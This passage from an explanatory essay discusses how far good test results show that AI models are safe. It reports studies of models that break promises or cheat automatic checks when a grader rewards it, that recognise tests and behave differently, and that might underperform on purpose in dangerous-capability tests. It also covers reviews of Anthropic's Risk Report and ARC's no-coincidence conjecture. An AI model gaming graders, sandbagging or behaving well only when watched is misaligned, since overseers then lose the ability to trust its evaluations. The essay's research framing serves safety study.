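| What the grader rewards | What OpenAI's leadership wants | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | Finishing the task | 24% | 9% |

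The late version broke its word 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, even though it also believed the company's leaders wanted honesty. A tester who saw only the 9 per cent from the other condition would think this version nearly always kept its word. The gap between the two conditions was 78 percentage points for the late version and 16 for the early one. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

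The gaps are more informative than the individual percentages. The late version broke its promise about as often before training on any documents as it did in the top row, so telling it that the grader rewarded finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

The method also worked on models that other people had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat on the automatic checks. In one test of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

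The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had also received no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model would behave like this. Accidental differences between the documents about graders and those about users could have biased the size of a gap, but they can't easily explain why it grew, because every version got the same documents. If the method finds no gap in some future model, that model may not follow its grader, or it may not have adopted the false beliefs.

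### When a model recognises the test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, its good test results may not hold outside the tests. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in about one test in 10,000. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 95 real conversations in 10,000. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests, but would not reveal the higher rate in real conversations.

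Williams and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They compared traditional tests with real conversations and with simulated deployment, their method of replaying old ones:

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | at most 14% | 5.4% |
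| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% | at most 0.05% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how people or programs are overseeing it | 0.84–76.0% | at most 0.3% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. The middle row includes only tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. This sign did not appear in tests of ability. The figures for simulated deployment are upper limits, calculated from the finding that all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

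The top row measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, which is easier than detecting one unprompted. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. Many of the real conversations that the copy mislabelled came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. The simulation also had an advantage here because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing another model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

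The bottom two rows count only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so their figures may be too low. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 per cent of a sample of training attempts, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was taking a grader into account, even though neither its instructions nor anything it wrote mentioned grading.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. Williams and colleagues had a language model read GPT-5.2's reasoning, and it judged that awareness of being tested affected decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Anthropic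 also thinks that they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect.

Højmark and colleagues also discuss another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader during training, its behaviour changed and its scores fell. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a model's own account of its reasons. But a grader in training is not quite the same as a test before release, and we can't tell from any of these findings how much more often a model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

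Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of ability. According to Kumari, Anthropic is concerned that a model might deliberately do badly when researchers test it for dangerous abilities. The model would then look less capable than it is.

### When a random sample is enough

For some predictions, it doesn't matter why a model behaves well. Suppose a company draws 100,000 replies at random from last week's conversations and finds that 50 contain an invented fact. If the model and its users stay the same, the company can expect roughly 37 to 66 per 100,000 next week. Roche and Sober made this kind of prediction about Joe's smoking, and it works whether the model invents facts to please a grader or for some other reason.

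Williams and colleagues make a similar case for testing models on a representative sample of real conversations. Testers then don't have to think of every possible failure in advance, but they do need enough conversations and a reliable way to spot misbehaviour. The method also removes most of the clues a model could use to recognise a test. Most of its forecasts were reasonably close to the real rates of misbehaviour.

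This seems right for fairly common, easily recognised behaviour in a setting that changes little. It doesn't extend to very rare failures or to a model with quite new abilities.

The setting includes any oversight of the model, and Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly enough to include a monitor that watches a model in real use. If a model behaves well because of the monitor, we can correctly predict from a random sample that it will keep behaving well while the monitor stays. A company deciding whether it can safely remove the monitor has the same problem as a government that relied on the Phillips curve, because its own decision may end the pattern.

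### Safety that depends on limited abilities

Companies also have to judge the risk of harm so severe that they can't wait to count cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely that the newer ones are severely misaligned without anyone having noticed, which projects a pattern from old models to new ones. It also argues from causes, claiming that the particular way Anthropic trained these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. Among its limitations, the report lists that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

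METR, the group that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

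The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

A puppy that has never stolen food from the table may be well trained, or it may be too small to reach. If it is too small, its good record is no reason to leave food on the table once it has grown. The same goes for a model that has caused no catastrophe because it isn't capable of causing one. On Bhogal's view, we should expect a pattern to continue only as far as its explanation extends, and a lack of capability can't explain why models that could cause a catastrophe would not. Those models may still be safe, for example because their training has worked, but the record of weaker models would be poor evidence of that.

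The explanation may not hold for long. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after getting much more access to internal data. It covers a different part of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

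### Must a surprising pattern have a reason?

Some researchers analyse a model's internal workings, hoping to find out why it does well. This assumes that there is a reason to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, it happens for a reason. His principle supports the assumption, at least within that field.

Gowers was trying to explain why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. For example, they believe that each digit makes up 10 per cent of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11 per cent, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one. It would be strange if such a reason had no visible effect on the first million digits.

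The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. The Center is a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. A circuit here is a fixed series of simple operations that turns one string of 0s and 1s into another. It is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that work on strings of 3n digits, and the following property:

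**P:** no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs completely at random, each of them would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about:

(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about a thousand of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

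The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such reason, and that a computer could check it. More exactly, there is a checking program that receives a circuit and a string of "advice", runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

1. For every reversible circuit that has property P, there is some advice that makes the program accept. The length of this advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
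2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n digits alone and scrambles the rest. It has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P, so it would be no great coincidence if it did. Advice that the first n digits never change should be enough to make the program accept, even though some circuits of this kind lack the property.

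If the program had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most experts think is false. Allowing errors on a small share of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because some circuit might have the property by chance.

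The Center formulated the conjecture in 2023. When it published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, it had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while, though its wider research still depended partly on the conjecture being true. There is little evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman, who works at the Center, reports that in experiments with small circuits, the reason for the property was obvious from looking at the circuit. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, under another plausible assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

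Jacob Hilton, also at the Center, accepts the objection that surprising things often happen by luck if we consider enough possibilities. Ten binary digits can pick out about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, we should expect about ten to happen without any special reason. The principle is meant for coincidences much too unlikely to explain this way. Hilton also says that the Center would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common among random circuits, since it would then not be a coincidence.

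The conjecture could also be true for a reason unrelated to explanations. An earlier version was about circuits that output 1 for every input. A program could have checked this well enough without any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The Center changed the property partly to rule this out, but it acknowledges that some clever form of sampling might work for the new version too.

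Even if Gowers is right, his principle is of limited use for prediction. Gauss's estimate of the number of primes below a given number is too high in every case anyone has checked. There is a good reason for this, but the pattern still fails for some larger numbers. Likewise, a model could pass all its tests because it does whatever its grader rewards. We would have to know the reason for a pattern to tell how far it extends.

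The Center hopes eventually to explain why a network does well on its training data, and to use that explanation to detect when the network produces an answer by some other mechanism. Such explanations might be far too complicated for people to understand, but a computer could still use them. *Competing with sampling* describes the Center's more recent and more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

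It may not always be feasible to tell one mechanism from another. The Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that, in theory, two mechanisms could differ in kind without any efficient method being able to tell them apart. If doing what users want and doing what a grader rewards were such a pair, even full access to a model's internal workings might not reveal which one produced its good results.
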